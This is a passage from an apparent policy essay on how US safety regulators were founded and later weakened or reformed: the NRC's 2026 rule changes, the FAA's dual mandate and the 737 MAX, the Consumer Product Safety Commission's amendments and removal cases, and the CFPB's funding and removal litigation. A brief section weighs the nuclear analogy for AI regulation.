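| Subject | Change | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reactors | New licensing route | Final since March |
| Test data | Companies may reuse results from reactors built under other departments | Final since October |
| Contested hearings | Strict completion dates | Final; applies from 3 December |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Fewer reviews | Takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
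| Radiation protection | Removal of a long-standing duty to reduce doses | Proposed in July |
| Licensing, oversight and siting | A rewrite of about 550 pages | Proposed in July |

The radiation proposal would remove a duty that has applied for about fifty years. NRC rules cap annual doses at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. They also require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those caps. If a design would expose some workers to 2 rem a year and cheap extra shielding would halve that, ALARA requires the shielding. Under the proposal, the design would meet the limit with or without it, although companies would have to take more precautions as doses rose towards the limit.

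Nieh compares ALARA to a rule that drivers must obey the speed limit and also go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist quoted in WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), calls the principle a fair idea but says that in practice it forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that removing it takes away the incentive to keep protecting people from doses below the caps.

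The industry's trade association says that companies will keep reducing doses anyway. One reason to believe this, given in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026), is that work is slower and more expensive in areas with more radiation. That argument is weaker for new plants, because their builders can save money now by installing less shielding. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Nieh expects the change to affect how companies choose shielding and materials for new reactors.

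The NRC did not do everything the order suggested. Trump had asked it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. The NRC kept the model because the evidence did not support declaring any dose safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) suggests that keeping the model makes the proposal easier to defend in court, since the NRC had reached the same conclusion in a review that ended in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since. The need to justify a rule to judges seems to have limited the changes the president could obtain.

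ALARA had no such protection. The NRC argues that the dose limits alone give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". On that view, ALARA is an extra requirement that the commission chose to add and can withdraw without asking Congress. The commission had already left the term out of its new licensing route for advanced reactors, as Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear*.

Trump's orders also opened a way around the NRC. The departments of Energy and Defense may authorise reactors on federal land under their own powers, and the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. An NRC rule lets a company use test data from such a reactor when it applies for a commercial licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* summarises comments from opponents, who warned about classified data and different risk thresholds.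 The NRC responded by adding a clause confirming that the rule would not change its safety standards, and promised to review each application independently.

Those reviews need experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most senior people, and the White House's budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more posts. The commission is also reducing outside scrutiny. It will no longer have to send licence renewal applications to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the body whose warning the AEC withheld in 1956. The committee will also stop regularly reviewing NRC safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), though the commission may still ask it for a particular study.

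Public participation has held up better. The 1954 Act provides for hearings on licences, and the new rule speeds them up without abolishing them. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, after receiving comments, the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers. McCubbins and colleagues thought procedures like these would protect a founding bargain, and here they let opponents object and win some concessions.

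The Act therefore still requires the NRC to find that a plant provides "adequate protection" before issuing a licence. But the commission is asking for fewer precautions beyond the dose limits and has fewer experienced people to check designs. Nobody can yet judge the effect on accidents or exposure, because no reactor licensed under the new rules has started operating.

### The Federal Aviation Act

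On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Civil and military controllers ran separate systems, and much of the country's airspace had no radar coverage. In April 1958 an airliner and an air force jet collided near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May another military jet hit an airliner over Maryland, and 12 people died. The next day Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create a single aviation agency, and Eisenhower signed it three months later, on 23 August.

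The speed is a little misleading, because a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, had already recommended an independent aviation agency in 1957, and much of the safety law came from the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. Airlines, pilots and the armed forces had also been arguing about airspace for years. The military gave up its separate control of airspace in peacetime and got a role for its officers inside the new agency. Passengers had no comparable group to represent them, although the collisions had made their safety the reason for the bill.

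The promotional duty also came from the 1938 law. The Federal Aviation Act directed the new agency's head to "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce". It also required him to regulate in the way that best promoted both the industry's development and its safety. When he set standards, he had to consider the airlines' duty to operate with the "highest possible degree of safety in the public interest". In 1967 the agency became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within a new Department of Transportation.

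The FAA's dual mandate lasted 38 years. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Crash investigators traced the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo hold. After a fire in 1988, they had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire-suppression equipment in such holds, but the FAA had refused because of the cost. The secretary of transportation, who had at first defended ValuJet's safety, asked Congress in June to make safety the FAA's only mission. President Clinton signed the change into law in October.

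### Whether the 1996 wording changed anything

The amendment made safety and security the "highest priorities in air commerce", deleted the reference to regulating for the industry's development, and changed the duty to promote air commerce into a duty to promote its safety. The FAA still had to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics". The legislators who settled the final text wanted to deal with a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety. They explained that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

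If we take that explanation at face value, we should not expect the FAA's behavior to have changed much. It did require fire protection in cargo holds in 1998, but after 110 deaths it would have been under heavy pressure to do so under either wording. Its earlier refusal did not depend on the promotional duty either. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and a safety agency without that duty could have refused for the same reason.

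The FAA's relationship with airlines remained close. In 2003 it began a programme that treated the companies it regulated as customers. Five years later, two inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft that had missed inspections for cracks. The FAA proposed fining the airline $10.2 million after the case became known. Congress had removed the promotional clause more than a decade earlier, so it cannot have been the main cause.

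Airline travel nevertheless became much safer. American carriers went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash. The 1996 amendment probably contributed little to this, because aircraft improved over the same period and a joint government-industry programme, begun in the late 1990s, targeted the most common causes of accidents. That programme relied on the close cooperation that critics of the dual mandate distrusted. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA had itself recorded 85 near misses around the airport in just over three years. The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it, a conflict of roles that the 1996 amendment did not address.

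### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft design. Since the 1950s, the law has let it authorise private individuals, often employees of the manufacturer, to approve work on its behalf. For a long time the FAA chose these people, and they reported to its engineers. A 2005 rule let manufacturers run the system. The company selects the employees, who report to its managers, and the FAA supervises the system as a whole. Congress encouraged more delegation in 2012 and again on 5 October 2018.

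Twenty-four days after that second law, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft had flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had not known enough about it to judge its safety.

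The FAA's response to the first crash is harder to blame on delegation. Its analysts estimated that, without a correction, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Although their mandate put safety first, officials judged the risk acceptable for a limited time. They issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, the agency grounded the MAX only once most other countries had done so.

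Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after an 18-month House committee investigation. The Act requires the FAA to approve the employees manufacturers assign to certification work, and it penalises managers who pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA cannot delegate certain decisions about new design features until it has examined the assumptions about how pilots will react. These duties are much more specific than the 1996 amendment, so it is easier to tell whether anyone is carrying them out.

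The record so far is mixed. The law also set a deadline two years away, after which the FAA could not approve new aircraft without modern cockpit alerts. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss it, so Congress exempted them in December 2022 and required other safety changes instead. In 2024 the FAA issued a rule requiring manufacturers to run formal safety-management systems. The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and only began to share that job again in September 2025. It limited MAX production after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024. The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, but it has supervised the company more closely than it did before the crashes.

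### The case for and against separation

Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, supports only part of the conclusion people often draw from such histories, that a government should never ask one body to promote and police the same industry. In statistical tests that Carrigan and Poole summarise, he found that regulators with substantial non-regulatory programmes were worse at meeting their goals than agencies that mainly regulate, such as the NRC, and agencies that hardly regulate at all. Staff surveys suggested that this was because employees of the mixed agencies were less sure how their work related to their agency's priorities.

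The performance scores came from the president's budget office under George W. Bush, and they measured whether programmes met their stated goals, not whether they prevented accidents. Congress may also tend to give several missions to agencies that work in difficult fields. Still, Carrigan's later paper, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, makes the finding more precise. It finds that agencies struggle largely because their programmes require them to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. Agencies that support one group and regulate another have less difficulty. The AEC and the early FAA supported and restrained the same companies, so they were in the group that struggles more.

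Separation also has drawbacks, as the history of the Minerals Management Service shows. This agency collected revenue from offshore oil companies and oversaw their drilling. The government broke it up after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, and many people thought that its interest in revenue had made it a lax regulator. Carrigan found that the two sides of the agency had worked largely apart, under different managers. Before the spill, reformers had wanted them to cooperate more, because the distance between them was making the agency worse at collecting money. The government had created the agency to combine these tasks, which two agencies had previously handled separately. Their failure to coordinate was costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

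*Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2017) presents a formal model of the trade-off in giving one agency several missions. Staff become less certain about priorities, but the tasks behind those missions may need coordination that a single organisation can sometimes provide better. Nuclear regulation has a version of this problem. The split of 1974 left most of the government's reactor research outside the NRC, and the 2026 rule on reusing test data is partly an attempt to bring that knowledge back into licensing. The rule also revives the old worry that a regulator will rely too heavily on people whose job is to get reactors built.

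A government can instead divide the work inside an agency, giving promotion and safety different managers, budgets and offices. That might have dealt with the AEC's worst failing, and in 1973 its chairman did move safety research away from the division that developed reactors. But a later head can undo an internal division more easily than a statute. The division would also do little to reduce public suspicion of a conflict, and that suspicion can destroy an agency even where the conflict did no harm.

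Separating promotion from safety seems most useful when one manager would otherwise have to choose which of them to spend the same money on. Neither separation nor a change in the law's wording protects a regulator from the president, Congress or the firms whose expertise it depends on. The NRC had been a separate body for fifty years when Trump ordered it to help quadruple nuclear capacity. The FAA delegated more work to Boeing after Congress had removed its duty to promote aviation. In both cases, the specific duties Congress wrote into law have been harder to avoid than general statements about priorities.

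### The nuclear comparison in writing about AI

Writers on AI governance often look to these regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and international bodies, but a newer group studies domestic safety regulation and treats the NRC and the FAA as possible models. Proposals in this group include a single outside regulator with expert staff, systems for reporting accidents and near misses, and liability rules based on nuclear law. Some writers also want AI developers to show that risks are below a set level before they proceed, much as reactor builders must satisfy the NRC.

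In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) looked for useful comparisons among US federal agencies, scoring each on features such as how many restrictions its rules contain, how often those rules mention risk assessment and how many of its staff have doctorates. The NRC came in the top 2% overall and the FAA in the top 4%, but the NRC was only about average for large fines against major companies. The scores help researchers choose cases. An agency can have thousands of strict rules and still enforce them badly, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues warn against reading the scores as endorsements.

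Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology point out that AI is software, which people can copy and inspectors cannot easily detect, while reactors and uranium are physical objects. AI also changes faster, has far more uses and comes mainly from private companies. Governments broadly agreed after Hiroshima that nuclear technology was dangerous, but they agree less about the dangers of AI. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative.

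AI differs from nuclear power in two further ways that matter for the design of a regulator. First, the AEC existed before the commercial nuclear industry and helped to create it, so the government began with most of the expertise. An AI regulator would face large companies from the start that already know more than its staff do, which is closer to the FAA's position with Boeing. Second, AI has no agreed equivalent of a radiation dose. When the NRC proposes to drop ALARA, numerical dose limits remain, and critics can calculate how much more exposure the change would allow. If an AI regulator's founding law required only "adequate protection", a later government could lower the standard, and outsiders would find it much harder to show that it had done so.

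## The US Consumer Product Safety Commission: who wrote the law and what was later removed

Congress took almost five years to produce the Consumer Product Safety Act, but only seven months for the first Atomic Energy Act and three months for the Federal Aviation Act. An expert commission investigated first, and both consumer groups and manufacturers had time to organise. Nine years after passing the Act, Congress repealed or rewrote much of what the two sides had fought over.

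### From a temporary commission to an Act

Until 1972 the US government regulated household products one hazard at a time. Kelman (1974) lists laws, the oldest from 1953, that covered flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys. In November 1967 Congress set up a temporary National Commission on Product Safety to investigate the products these laws did not cover. Its seven members included a retired head of product testing at the retailer Sears and the chief counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee, which later handled the Senate's bill.

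The commission reported in June 1970. It linked household products to 20 million injuries a year, 110,000 permanent disabilities and 30,000 deaths, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's hearing record, *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970). Those totals include accidents that no redesign would have prevented, but in some cases a simple change would have helped. For instance, glass in sliding doors and similar panels caused about 150,000 injuries a year, and safety glass does not break into jagged pieces.

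The commission put much of the blame on voluntary standards. Manufacturers agreed on these among themselves, so the least responsible companies could keep them weak, and nobody could enforce them. The commission recommended an independent agency that could set mandatory standards, ban products and order recalls. It also wanted triple damages for people injured by a deliberate violation, and a Consumer Safety Advocate whose only job would be to argue for consumers before the agency.

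President Nixon's administration agreed that the government needed new powers but wanted to give them to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), whom the president could fire at will. In June 1972 the Senate instead passed a bill that would have moved even the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) work from HEW to a new independent agency. The administration had already asked for a 70% increase in the FDA's budget, which Democrats saw as an attempt to head off reform. Consumer advocates accused drug companies of lobbying the House to keep the FDA in HEW.

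The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Consumer product safety act* (1972) lists 13 days of hearings on the competing bills between November 1971 and February 1972. Little was still in dispute when the bill reached the full House in September. The Congressional Record (1972) shows that the House allowed two hours for general debate, and Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 588* gives the result as 319 to 50. The final law created an independent Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and left the FDA in HEW. Nixon signed it on 27 October 1972.

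### What each side obtained

The safety duty in the U.S. Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) is "to protect the public against unreasonable risks of injury associated with consumer products". The Act does not define "unreasonable", and people still argue about whether a risk is unreasonable if the victim was careless. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission* argues that nothing in the law or its history allows the agency to hold back because a parent was negligent. The 1970 report supports that reading, since it rejected the common view that an injured consumer must have misused the product.

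Consumer advocates got the independent commission they wanted, with five members serving staggered seven-year terms and no more than three from one party. The president could remove members for neglect of duty or malfeasance "but for no other cause", a slightly narrower list of grounds than the one for members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The CPSC also had to send its budget requests to Congress and the president's budget office at the same time, so Congress would know if the White House had cut them.

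Advocates also won an unusually strong right to petition. Anyone could ask the CPSC to write, amend or revoke a rule, and it had 120 days to answer. For petitions filed from late October 1975, petitioners who were refused or got no answer could sue, and the judge would look at the evidence afresh. If the petitioner proved that the product presented an unreasonable risk and that the CPSC's inaction unreasonably exposed people to it, the judge had to order the agency to start writing a rule, but could not dictate what it said.

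They had less success with other parts of the law. Congress dropped the proposed Consumer Safety Advocate and gave consumer and community representatives five of the 15 seats on an advisory council that the CPSC could choose to consult. The law let people injured by a knowing violation sue for their losses, but not for triple damages.

Manufacturers gained a large say in how the CPSC wrote its rules. Before drafting a standard, the agency had to invite outsiders to submit an existing one or offer to write a new one. It had to accept at least one competent offer unless an existing standard was adequate. While the "offeror" wrote its standard, the CPSC generally could not draft its own, unless the offeror was making no progress or the only offeror was a company that made or sold the product.

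The CPSC then had to make written findings about the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, the rule's effect on their price and usefulness, and ways to limit disruption to business. It also had to find the rule "reasonably necessary" and in the public interest. A court could uphold the rule only if "substantial evidence" supported these findings, so a manufacturer could defeat a rule by showing that one finding lacked such evidence. Companies also obtained a ban on state standards that differed from a federal standard for the same risk, and a requirement that the CPSC notify them before publishing information that identified them.

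Moe used the CPSC as a case study in his 1989 chapter, and Wikisum quotes his conclusion that the agency's structure was "a means of political attack and defense". The Act mostly fits that description. Advocates, who expected unfriendly presidents, got fixed terms, removal protection and access to the courts. Their opponents got the slow procedures and required findings Moe would have expected them to seek. The offeror clause is particularly good evidence for his view, because it let outside groups write the first draft of each standard two years after an official inquiry had condemned the standards that industry wrote for itself.

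Manufacturers had aims besides weakening the agency. Many preferred one federal rule to a different one in each state, and the Act lists uniform national standards among its purposes. The clauses also did not always help the side that had wanted them. In August 1973 the lawnmower manufacturers' association petitioned the CPSC to adopt the industry's existing standard. The CPSC decided to develop a new one instead and chose Consumers Union, a consumer group, as the offeror that would draft it.

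### Early delays and changes

The Act allowed the CPSC 270 days from the opening notice to issue a final rule, unless the agency gave reasons for an extension. The lawnmower rule took more than four years and appeared in February 1979. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the CPSC's first standard, on swimming pool slides, because the evidence did not support them. By 1981 the agency had completed only about half a dozen standards under the Act, along with several bans and a larger number of rules under older laws.

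Congress changed the founding law several times in these years. Campaigners had petitioned the CPSC under one of its older laws to ban handgun ammunition and high-tar cigarettes, and judges had ruled that it could consider both. In 1976 Congress removed both powers. The same law made the agency more independent by stopping the White House from vetting its staff appointments. According to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal statutes, in 1978 Congress also let the CPSC begin a proceeding by announcing that it would write the standard itself. This dealt with one of the worst problems in the original procedure.

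The CPSC also paid the costs of individuals and groups who took part in its proceedings, much as McCubbins and colleagues later recommended for interests that are hard to organise. The payments lasted about nine years and effectively stopped after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

### The 1981 amendments

Reagan's budget director wanted to abolish the CPSC. Congress kept it but rewrote its procedures in the large budget act of August 1981. The amendments repealed the special right to petition the CPSC, leaving only the weaker general right to petition any federal agency. They ended the offeror system and replaced the advisory council with temporary scientific panels. They also stopped the CPSC from prescribing a product's design, so new standards could only set performance requirements or require warnings and instructions.

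The most important change made voluntary standards the normal way to deal with a hazard. The CPSC must now rely on a voluntary standard if following it would adequately reduce the risk and "substantial compliance" is likely. For example, if the makers of 90% of space heaters follow an adequate industry standard, the CPSC may be unable to impose it on the makers of the other 10%, even if those heaters cause most of the fires.

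If the CPSC writes a mandatory rule, it must publish a cost-benefit analysis. It must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, that the rule is the least burdensome way to reduce the risk adequately, and that any relevant voluntary standard is inadequate or unlikely to attract enough compliance. The "substantial evidence" test from 1972 also applies to these new findings.

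The agency also shrank, from about 980 posts in 1980 to fewer than 600 by the mid-1980s and about 400 in 2007. Robert Adler, who became a commissioner in 2009, counted only nine rules completed under the cost-benefit procedure in the three decades after 1981. That is a sharp fall from an already modest rate, especially as his count includes rules under older laws.

The CPSC could still act against individual companies. *Back Door Rulemaking*, by Scanlon and Rogowsky, described an agency "easing itself out of rulemaking" and using recalls and other individual cases to get similar results. Terrence Scanlon was a commissioner at the time. But a recall usually comes after a product is in people's homes, whereas a standard applies to every company before it sells anything.

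Some companies that had supported the 1981 amendments later asked Congress to make particular industry standards mandatory, according to Tablo's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, an account on a self-publishing site. They had found that voluntary standards did not displace state laws, and states were becoming more active.

### The 2007 toy recalls and the 2008 reform

In 2007 toy companies recalled millions of products made in China. Some, including Thomas & Friends wooden trains and several Mattel toys, had lead in their paint. Mattel also recalled millions of toys with small, powerful magnets that could tear the intestines of a child who swallowed more than one. The CPSC had limited lead in paint since the 1970s, so the toys with lead paint broke an existing rule that too few people were enforcing. No specific mandatory standard covered the magnets.

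The CPSC was poorly equipped to respond. Since the early 1990s Congress had funded only three of its five commissioners. After the chairman left in 2006, the remaining two could not hold formal votes for several months of 2007, until Congress temporarily changed the quorum. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* notes that cuts to staff and resources had led many observers to doubt whether the agency could do its job.

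The reform passed the House 424 to 1 and the Senate 89 to 3. It set strict limits on lead in children's products, required independent testing before sale and turned the main voluntary toy standard into law. It raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million. It also created a public database of injury reports, restored funding for five commissioners and authorised larger budgets.

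Congress also ordered the CPSC to write rules for cribs, strollers and other durable infant products, at a rate of two every six months. Each rule had to be at least as strict as the industry's standard, and the CPSC did not have to make the findings required since 1981. The CPSC has completed more than 20 of these rules. For most other products, the 2008 law kept the requirement to make findings and the preference for voluntary standards. It did not restore the 1972 right to petition.

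### The commissioners lose their protection

In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr., without claiming neglect of duty or malfeasance. A district judge reinstated them in June, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on the president's power to remove commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress created many agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

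On 23 July 2025, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while the case continued. In a brief, unsigned decision, the Court reasoned that the CPSC exercised executive power in much the same way as the National Labor Relations Board, whose dismissed member it had already declined to reinstate. The Court did not settle whether the removal clause was constitutional, but its decision put the three commissioners out of office. One of the two Republicans left the following month, so Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, was alone at an agency whose statute normally requires at least two members for a vote.

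On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not constitutionally protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people who exercise the president's executive power must answer to him, so he must be able to remove them at will. Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner, argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it designed its agencies. The majority replied that this reliance was the problem, because agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress.

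The 1935 decision now leaves open only the possibility that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the rule. The Court did not define executive power precisely, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), it includes issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them inside the agency and suing in the government's name. The CPSC does all three. *Slaughter* dealt only with the FTC, so the CPSC's removal clause is still in the statute, but it is very unlikely to stop another dismissal. There are more than two dozen similar agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history,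 and few new regulators could make a similar claim.

A new multi-member safety regulator could still have fixed terms and a limit on members from one party, but the president could end a term early and leave the seat empty. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set a quorum or require more than a bare majority for decisions. If a five-member body needed four votes, for example, three members from the president's party could not loosen or tighten a rule by themselves, and with too few members in office the body could do nothing. These requirements might protect existing safety rules quite well, but they would do little for a new regulator that had not written any, because opponents could block its work by keeping seats vacant.

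Congress could also assign investigation and research to a separate body without enforcement powers, whose members might still qualify for removal protection. The Court has not ruled on such a body. In his concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given agencies such broad powers without removal protection. He added that Congress might now need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back.

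### Founding clauses or later politics

The CPSC's duty to protect the public has outlasted most of the arrangements meant to support it. The legal database CounselStack lists no amendments to the section of the Act containing that duty.

| Part of the 1972 Act | Later changes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect the public | None | In force |
| Removal protection | Undermined by *Boyle* and *Slaughter* | In the text, probably unenforceable |
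| Right to petition, backed by the courts | Repealed in 1981 | Gone |
| Standards written by offerors | Optional from 1978, repealed in 1981 | Gone |
| Findings before a rule | Much stricter from 1981 | In force, with exceptions for many children's products |
| Power to order recalls | Strengthened in 2008 | In force |

The best evidence that the founding clauses did lasting harm comes from the 1970s, when the CPSC had its largest staff but still completed very few standards under the new Act. Courts used the 1972 Act's "substantial evidence" test to strike down some of the agency's work, including a 1982 ban on a type of home insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The founders also authorised spending for only three years, so the agency had to keep returning to Congress for renewal. In 1981 its opponents used one of those renewals to rewrite the law.

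Even so, I don't blame the founders for most of the later decline. Congress had abolished the offeror system, an obstacle to rulemaking, by 1981. The agency then wrote fewer rules, because the election that led to this change also brought in people who wanted less regulation. Congress and successive presidents cut the staff by more than half without dismissing any commissioners. Nothing in the founding law could have guaranteed enough inspectors to find lead paint on toys in 2007.

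The CPSC's record since 2008 shows that the wording of the law still matters a great deal. With the same staff and leadership, the agency completed a series of infant-product rules under the simpler procedure but had trouble with rules that required the 1981 findings. Courts threw out its 2014 standard for magnet sets and its 2022 standard for custom window blinds, whose cords can strangle children, partly because of flaws in the cost-benefit analysis. The difference is large enough to suggest that the required findings held the agency back, although infant products may also be easier to regulate because each already had an industry standard to build on. Congress added the most difficult of these findings nine years after it founded the agency.

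The decline's effect on injuries is harder to determine. EBSCO's *Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972* reports that the rate of deaths and injuries linked to consumer products fell by 30% in the thirty years after the Act, even though the CPSC was shrinking for most of that time. Its early rules may have kept reducing injuries as people replaced old products, and recalls continued, but better technology and medical care could have produced much of the drop.

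In 2025 the White House proposed moving the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an Act of Congress. Nixon had wanted to put that work in the department's predecessor.

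## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: a regulator built to resist political control

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a regulator for mortgages and credit cards, modeled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). She wrote that lenders could sell a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of putting a family on the street, though shops could not sell a toaster with the same chance of burning the house down. In 2010, after bad mortgages had helped cause a financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and gave it more protection from later politicians than the CPSC ever had.

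### From proposal to law

The Obama administration proposed the agency in June 2009, and President Obama signed the law that created it, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010. Until then, seven federal agencies had shared the work of protecting borrowers, and most of them put it second to keeping banks solvent. The 2009 proposal would have put a five-member board in charge and required lenders to offer simple, standard loans alongside their own products.

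A coalition of consumer groups, trade unions and civil rights organisations supported the plan, and the Chamber of Commerce and the main banking associations opposed it. Its sponsors dropped the standard loans within three months. In December 2009 the House voted 223 to 208 against replacing the agency with a council of existing regulators. In the Senate, Democrats needed a few Republican votes to end debate. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Banking Committee, placed the agency inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to try to win over Republicans who disliked a free-standing agency. Three Republicans voted for the final bill, which passed 60 to 39.

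Businesses with a presence in every congressional district won concessions in the negotiations over the Act. Banks and credit unions with assets of up to $10 billion must follow the bureau's rules, but their existing regulators examine them. The Act exempts most car dealers from the bureau's authority entirely, although the Defense Department wanted them covered to protect soldiers from bad loans. It also forbids the bureau to cap interest rates and requires it to consult small businesses before proposing many of its rules. A council of financial regulators can set aside a rule that endangers the banking system.

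### The protections and how they were meant to work

Congress dropped the board and gave the agency a single director with a five-year term. A single director can decide quickly, and opponents cannot deadlock the agency or deprive it of a quorum by leaving seats empty, as happened at the CPSC. The president could remove the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

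The Federal Reserve funds the bureau. The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed must transfer that amount, up to a cap. From 2013 the cap was 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The appropriations committees may not review this money, and the director does not need the White House budget office's consent. Congress therefore has to pass a law to cut the bureau's funding and cannot do so simply by failing to pass a budget. Dodd's compromise, a concession to the agency's critics, made this arrangement easy to write and so helped produce the bureau's strongest protection.

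The Act also imposes many mandatory duties, using the word "shall" rather than the "may" that marks a discretionary power. This wording affects whether a court can make the bureau act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In a 2004 case about public land, it added that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action.

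The bureau's general safety duty is mandatory but vague. The bureau "shall seek to implement and, where applicable, enforce" consumer finance law, so that markets are "fair, transparent, and competitive". A judge would struggle to say how many investigations that requires. Compliance with other clauses is much easier to check, such as the one requiring a free telephone number, a website and a database for complaints.

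### Removal and funding in the Supreme Court

In the first serious attack on the bureau, 44 Republican senators announced in May 2011 that they would not confirm anyone as its sole director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. Without a director, the bureau could not use all its new powers over payday lenders and other companies that are not banks. Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a Senate recess in January 2012, but the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

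When Cordray left in 2017, President Trump made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, acting head of the bureau. Mulvaney requested no money from the Fed for one quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. The funding clause had protected the bureau from Congress, but it left the size of each request to the director.

The Supreme Court struck down the removal clause next. Seila Law, a California firm that sold debt-relief services, had refused to hand over documents to the bureau, arguing that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. In June 2020 the Court agreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress could not give so much executive power to a single official whom the president could not dismiss at will. He did not overturn the older rulings on multi-member commissions, though the Court's 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission has since removed most of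 their value as precedent. Seven justices agreed that the rest of the law could survive without the removal clause, so the bureau kept its powers, duties and funding.

Presidents of both parties have used *Seila Law* to replace the bureau's director. President Biden obtained the resignation of Trump's director on his first day in office, almost three years before her term ended. Trump dismissed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025, when Chopra had about twenty months of his term left. If the removal clause had survived, a director hostile to much of the bureau's earlier work would have run it for most of Biden's presidency, and Chopra could have stayed until late 2026. Removal protection keeps directors in office whether or not they care about the safety duty.

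The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding clause in May 2024, by seven votes to two. Payday lenders had argued that the Constitution required Congress to approve the bureau's money more directly, and a federal appeals court had agreed in 2022. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. Dodd-Frank identifies both, and the Constitution does not require a new vote every year.

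### The attempted shutdown

Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, took over as the bureau's acting director in February 2025. He ordered staff to stop work, and according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*, the only exceptions were tasks required by law or explicitly approved. The bureau also closed its headquarters, cancelled contracts and declined further money from the Fed.

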